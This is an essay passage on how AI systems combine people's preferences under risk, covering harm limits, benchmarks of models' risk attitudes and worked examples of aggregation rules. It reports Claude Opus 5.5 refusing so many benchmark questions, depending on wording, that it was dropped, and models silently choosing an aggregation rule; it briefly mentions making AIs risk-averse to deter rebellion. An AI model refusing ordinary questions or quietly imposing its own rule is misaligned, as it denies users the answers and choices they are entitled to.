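| | Ann's gain from A instead of B | Bob's gain from A instead of B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Question 2 | 3 | −1 |

A model that maximises total welfare always picks A. Compared with tossing a coin, Ann gains 1.75 per question on average and Bob loses 0.75. If nobody may lose more than 0.25 on average, the best model tosses a coin on question 1 and picks A on question 2, so Ann gains 0.75 and Bob loses 0.25. These answers also maximise a weighted sum in which Bob counts twice as much as Ann. In general, a harm limit raises the weight of anyone who would otherwise lose more than it allows.

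Under the same framework, if the questions in training match those in use, a model trained with pooled RLHF has the same average impact as one that picks a random annotator for each question and copies their choice. When annotators are perfectly consistent, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences to such a model. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can gain by misreporting, but their warning is about a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer.

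Copying random annotators can greatly reduce total welfare when a minority cares intensely about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite. The loss was more moderate in four sets of real choices. The table compares the total welfare from copying a random participant with the highest achievable total, assuming the participant's choices are perfectly consistent.

| Data set | Choices | Welfare lost |
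|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | answers from language models | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | which charity gets donated food | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% |

In the Community Alignment data, which cover 2,387 people, some participants did worse than they would have with coin tosses. This happened under pooled RLHF, under random copying and even when the model maximised total welfare. Harm limits prevented losses beyond the chosen level, but tighter limits reduced average welfare by more. Most of that reduction came from protecting a few people with unusual preferences, but it is hard to be sure who they are. When the researchers split each person's choices in half and estimated everyone's effect on everyone else from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39.

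The assumption of linear utility seems less of a problem. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data, and ignoring them reduced welfare by at most 4% in any data set.

However, the limits apply to a person's average welfare over all questions. Suppose a model's answers bring someone a gain of 1 on 999 questions and a loss of 900 on the thousandth. The average is still positive, so a rule that nobody may lose on average would permit the loss. Limits on a group's average welfare can similarly permit severe harm to one member.

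### Measuring models with even-odds gambles

Researchers can also measure a trained model's risk attitude directly. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose between a sure number of tokens (points in a game) and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount one token at a time, repeated each question, and fitted a curve to the answers. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve predicts that the model picks each option half the time.

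The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, but a certainty equivalent of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. A neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9. If it takes the sure amount when the two options tie at 10, the estimate falls halfway between 9 and 10. (A neutral model that gambled in a tie would score about 10.5, so Llama 4 Maverick's 10.44 in the next table needn't indicate a taste for risk.)

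The models played for themselves, for a human and for another AI. In the last two cases, their instructions were to estimate what the human or other AI would prefer.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
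| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

Five of the nine models were reliably more cautious for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3 showed the largest difference, followed by GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 treated everyone the same. (Forethought's proposal in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) to make AI systems risk-averse about their own resources has a different purpose, which is to make rebellion less attractive to them.)

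Most models became more cautious when the tokens had consequences. In some versions, tokens determined how much computing power an AI would get or how strongly its developers would steer it towards helpful behaviour. In another, each token was worth $10 to a person. Of the 20 reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 again didn't change its choices.

### The drift towards risk neutrality

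Newer models tend to be closer to risk neutrality. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using realistic scenarios as well as tokens. In every family except GLM, the newer model chose the option with the lower expected value less often.

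Most of the older models also worked out the expected value correctly but more often let details of the scenario override it, so better arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main reason for the difference. Among OpenAI's models, the share of expected-value-maximising answers that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These figures come from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their choices.

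A simple rule would also explain why newer models give more stable answers. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the questions, reversed the order of the options and added irrelevant facts, then measured how far the certainty equivalent moved. Their stability scores measure this spread, so a higher score means less stability. Presenting the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens but didn't change those of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. (The paper at one point calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, which reverses the scale.) Stable answers are easier to predict, but a model that multiplies and adds the stated numbers in every situation can miss a good reason for caution.

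### Larger stakes and realistic choices

A model that is risk neutral in a token game may not be when more is at stake. Mikaelson and colleagues offered six models an even chance of winning half or one and a half times a given sum, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value, and the table shows roughly what share of it each model would give up to avoid the gamble.

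| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |

Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutrality throughout. If the payoff is a person's whole wealth, someone with CRRA would give up the same share at every stake, 13% for γ = 1 and 25% for γ = 2. For someone with CARA, the share would rise from almost nothing to almost 50% as the stakes grew a few thousandfold. The four models in the table are much closer to CRRA, but their relative risk aversion increases slowly with the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked this up from human behaviour in their training data, or that safety training made them more careful when more is at stake.

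The models also faced 13 realistic decisions, again with even odds. Most models were close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only when investing teachers' pensions, while Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six scenarios. It was most risk-averse about its own autonomy. In one case, it accepted permission to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review instead of an even chance of 80 or 10. Its stated reason was that oversight catches errors it can't always detect itself.

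This explanation resembles Anthropic's published rules. Anthropic wants all current Claude models to be "broadly safe", which it defines as not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also asks Claude to be helpful to society as well as to "the people it works with or on behalf of". Neither principle specifies how much expected value a model should give up to reduce variance. The principles also can't fully explain Opus 5's caution, since Sonnet 5 comes from the same company and was close to risk-neutral in the token game.

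Cautious models can also refuse to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, so at least some of these refusals seem to depend on the question's wording.

### Small chances of disaster

Every gamble in the benchmark had even odds, so Mikaelson and colleagues did not test small chances of extreme outcomes, which they acknowledge are especially important for safety. Some of their scenarios had a threshold, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Models that were cautious in these cases stayed cautious when the wording changed, but this may not hold for rare catastrophes, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that a dam fails.

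An AI system's answers about even-odds gambles are compatible with almost any attitude to a rare disaster. When tokens were worth money to a person, Opus 5 valued an even chance of $200 or nothing at about $79. The table gives three explanations of that answer and what each would imply for the original reservoir decision, treating one dollar as equal to one euro.

| Explanation | Value of raising the water, per resident |
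|---|---|
| Utility is linear, and the risk function is p^1.34 | gain of €878 |
| Utility is CRRA, and the prize is the person's whole wealth (γ = 0.26) | gain of €889 |
| Utility is CRRA, and the person already has €100,000 (γ ≈ 440) | loss of almost €90,000 |

The last explanation is hard to believe because it implies an absurd fear of large losses, though economists face the same puzzle with people who refuse favourable small bets. The benchmark can't rule out this explanation or any less extreme one. To find out how a model would manage the reservoir, researchers would have to vary the probability of a dam failure as well as the size of the loss.

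## One decision worked through under different rules

Suppose an AI system must choose for 1,000 people between leaving things as they are and adopting a new policy. The policy brings everyone a gain of 0.2 with probability 99% and a loss of 2 with probability 1%. Of these people, 900 are bold, with a CARA coefficient of 1, and 100 are cautious, with a coefficient of 3. Each person's utility is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax))/a,

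where x is the change from the present and a is the coefficient. No change has a utility of zero, and a very small gain is worth the same to everyone. The policy's expected utility is then

Bold: 0.99 × 0.1813 − 0.01 × 6.389 = +0.116

Cautious: 0.99 × 0.1504 − 0.01 × 134.14 = −1.19.

A majority vote adopts the policy by 900 to 100. A planner who imagines a single person with the average coefficient, 1.2, also adopts it, because that person's expected utility is +0.093. But the equal-weight sum of everyone's utilities rejects it:

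0.9 × 0.1156 − 0.1 × 1.1925 = −0.015 per head.

Summing everyone's utility and using the average person's utility give different answers because the disutility of the disaster grows roughly exponentially with a. The average person would lose 8.4 units of utility in a disaster, but the average loss across the group is 19.2, and the 100 cautious people account for 70% of the group's total loss.

A designer defending a majority vote would have to explain why the strength of people's preferences doesn't matter. Peitler and Schlag repeat an example in which four of five children prefer the option that gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, although it leaves the fifth to die of a curable illness. The average-person rule is hard to defend because it ignores how widely people differ. An AI system that relied on its own attitude to risk might end up close to this rule anyway. *Some Large Language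 Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds that models' attitudes fall in a narrow band near the human average, while people range from extremely cautious to very aggressive.

### How zero-to-one scaling reverses the sum

Now give each person's worst possible outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. The policy scores 0.99 for everyone, because it offers a 99% chance of the best outcome. No change scores 0.9724 for a bold person and 0.9989 for a cautious one. The policy therefore gains each bold person 0.0176 and costs each cautious person 0.0089, and the sum accepts it:

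0.9 × 0.0176 − 0.1 × 0.0089 = +0.015 per head.

Scaling divides bold people's utilities by 6.6 and cautious people's by 134, which reduces a cautious person's weight relative to a bold person's to about a twentieth of what it was. Making no change can score at most 1, so the policy can't lower anyone's score by more than 0.01, however much they dread the disaster. Cautious people would have to make up about two thirds of the group to block the policy, whereas 89 out of 1,000 would be enough without scaling.

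This limit on each person's influence is also the main argument for scaling. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that scaling stops people from outweighing others by reporting extremely high utilities. If a cautious person overstated their coefficient as 4, their reported loss from the policy would grow sixfold in the unscaled sum, but only from 0.0089 to 0.0098 after scaling. However, Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their scale treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Many cautious people would dispute that assumption.

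A designer would also have to defend the choice of outcomes used to set the scale. If the scale ran only from no change to the intended gain, the policy would score −0.22 per head and be rejected. If the scale were extended downwards, the policy would be accepted once the worst outcome on it was a loss of about 0.27. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Kenneth Arrow with noticing this kind of reversal in 1951.

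Scaling works against a minority with a lot at stake here, but it doesn't always. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a firm can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Under the single price, adults gain $18,750 and students lose $7,500, so consumers as a whole are better off in money terms. But adults have much more money at stake across the range of possible prices, so scaling shrinks their gain more. If there are as many students as adults, the scaled sum is higher with separate prices.

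Another way to set the scale is to equalise the variance of each person's utilities. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively prefers this method for giving people or moral theories an equal say. If the three outcomes have equal weight in calculating the variance, the planner accepts the policy here. The paper also warns against setting a new scale for every decision, because this can lead a planner to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If the scale covered only the two options on offer, with the policy treated as one option, each person's preferred option would score 1 and the other 0, so adding the scores would amount to a majority vote.

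Fleurbaey and Zuber's rule equalises marginal utilities at the poverty line. If the line is at the present level, the rule gives the original sum. If the line is more than 0.07 below that level, the rule accepts the policy. A designer would therefore have to justify exactly where the line is set.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, narrow the choice of scale, but say that choosing between units takes further economic or ethical arguments. They call utilities comparable if they share a unit of measurement, and prove that, when people's preferences are varied enough, sums of comparable utilities take one of three forms or a simple combination of them. The planner can add up ordinary expected utilities, add up zero-to-one utilities, or use the Nash social welfare function, which in effect multiplies people's expected utilities together. With the disaster as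 the zero point, the policy does better under the Nash function, because the geometric mean of people's scores is 0.990 with it and 0.975 without it.

### Sharing the gain and the loss

If people can instead divide the total gain or loss among themselves, the group's risk tolerance is 900 × 1 + 100 × ⅓ = 933.3, which gives a coefficient of 1,000/933.3 = 1.07 for the average outcome per person. The policy's expected utility is then +0.108 per person, so the group accepts the policy.

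Each bold person would gain 0.214 if all went well and lose 2.14 in a disaster. Each cautious person would gain 0.071 or lose 0.71. In effect, cautious people give up most of their gain to insure themselves against most of the loss. The arrangement is as good as a sure gain of 0.123 for a bold person and 0.041 for a cautious one, so everyone would vote for it.

To justify acceptance on these grounds, a designer would have to show that the payments will be made. Eliashberg and Winkler also assume that the payoff can be divided without limit, which isn't true of deaths or a ruined landscape. Partial payments could still be enough. The equal-weight sum would favour the policy if people made about 3% of the planned transfers, but cautious people would oppose it until about 68% were made.

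Adding up certainty equivalents, without any transfers, also leads to accepting the policy. The policy is equivalent to a sure gain of 0.123 for each bold person and a sure loss of 0.507 for each cautious one, an average gain of 0.060. Caradonna and Raines caution against adding up money values this way. In one of their examples, the total money value ranks two tax reforms in the opposite order from the sum of comparable utilities. A designer who used this rule would have to justify assuming that a given sum of money matters equally to everyone, even in a disaster.

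### How much caution reverses each decision

The table shows how likely the disaster would have to be to change the decision under each rule. The last column assumes that everyone uses Buchak's risk-weighted utility with p², which almost doubles the weight of a rare disaster. The lowest-utility rule protects whichever member does worst. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Score of the policy | Decision at 1% | Break-even probability | Break-even with p² |
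|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 900 to 100 | accept | 2.76% | 1.39% |
| Efficient sharing | +0.108 | accept | 2.50% | 1.26% |
| Zero-to-one sum | +0.015 | accept | 2.49% | 1.25% |
| Average person | +0.093 | accept | 2.08% | 1.05% |
| Sum of certainty equivalents | +0.060 | accept | 1.68% | 0.84% |
| Equal-weight sum | −0.015 | reject | 0.92% | 0.46% |
| Lowest utility | −1.19 | reject | 0.11% | 0.06% |

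Squaring the probabilities reverses the decision only under the rule that sums certainty equivalents. At Buchak's limit of reasonable caution, the disaster's weight is about 2.6%, which also reverses the decision under the average-person, zero-to-one and sharing rules. A designer who wanted this extra caution would have to justify their choice of risk function as well as their method of combining utilities.

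A concave transform can also reverse an acceptance. Let V be the average zero-to-one utility, and let the planner maximise the expected value of −e^(−bV). The planner rejects the policy once b exceeds about 1.65. At that value, a small improvement counts about 5.2 times as much when everyone is at their worst outcome as when everyone is at their best. With b at 2, the planner would reject the policy even if all 1,000 people were bold and wanted it. A planner using the equal-weight sum already rejects the policy, and a concave transform can only reinforce that rejection.

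Now suppose half of each group thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% and the other half thinks it is 5%. The vote is tied at 500 to 500, because everyone, cautious or bold, would accept a risk of 0.1% and refuse one of 5%. Averaging the estimates gives 2.55%, at which every rule in the table except majority vote would reject the policy. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.72%, at which every rule except the lowest-utility one would accept it.

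*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gives an axiomatic argument for averaging people's probabilities and adding up their utilities, each scaled from zero to one. Under that method the policy narrowly loses, scoring 0.9745 against 0.9751 for no change. Under efficient sharing the policy wins, because the group then acts on a geometric mean of people's probabilities. A designer would have to defend giving the most worried people as much influence as the first method does, or as little as the second.

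### Who should choose the rule?

If nobody specifies a rule, an AI system may choose one without saying so. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three language models the ratings that two users had assigned to five options. In the main cases, one option had the highest total and another had the highest minimum. When the prompt gave no rule for combining the ratings, the models still recommended a single option 93% to 98% of the time. The table shows how often that option had the highest total.

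| Model | Invented ratings | Real film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% |

All three models applied either rule without error when told which one to use. When users kept the choice of rule for themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked which to apply. But when a prompt didn't specify a rule, repeating it changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases. Telling a model to maximise total utility would still not settle the decision for the 1,000 people, because whether acceptance or rejection gives the highest total depends on the utility scale.

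*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) recommends voting rules for AI systems that serve many people because these rules avoid the problem of scale. One proposed rule would let any 10% of the people veto 10% of the possible policies. If the system may randomise, this rule would have it adopt the policy with 90% probability. That would improve a cautious person's expected utility only from −1.19 to −1.07, so the designer would have to explain why anyone should leave such a decision to chance.

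*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in high-stakes settings, predictive performance alone doesn't justify a rule for combining preferences, and that the rule may need to be justified through public participation or institutions. It also asks researchers to report which preferences a safety limit excludes, who set the limit, and whether it silences some groups more than others. The 1,000 people could judge a rule more easily if they could see which decisions it would reverse.

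### The inputs that are hardest to measure

The hardest input to determine is the relative scale of different people's utilities, because their choices don't reveal it. In the original sum, reducing the weight of cautious people's utilities by 13% would reverse the decision. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe four ways to compare utilities, all of them disputed: counting the smallest differences in well-being that people notice, asking people how satisfied they are, imagining oneself in their place, and fixing the scale by convention.

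Practical systems have to adopt some convention for combining people's preferences. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proposes combining stakeholders' views on how to allocate donor hearts by treating each person's weights on the criteria as a vector, scaling each vector to length one and averaging them. It notes that designers could instead make each person's weights add up to one. If one person cares only about criterion A and another cares equally about A and B, B ends up with 41% as much weight as A under the first method and 33% under the second.

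Cautious people's attitude to very large losses is almost as hard to measure. If their coefficient of risk aversion were 2.9 instead of 3, the equal-weight sum would accept the policy, and no survey or experiment measures it that precisely. The zero-to-one sum is much less sensitive to this error, because its decision would be the same however high the coefficient was.

The probability of disaster is easier to define but still hard to estimate when disasters are rare. Under the equal-weight sum, the policy fails if that probability is 1% and passes if it is 0.9%. Even if 10,000 independent trials produced 100 disasters, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8% to 1.2%, which is too wide to settle the decision.
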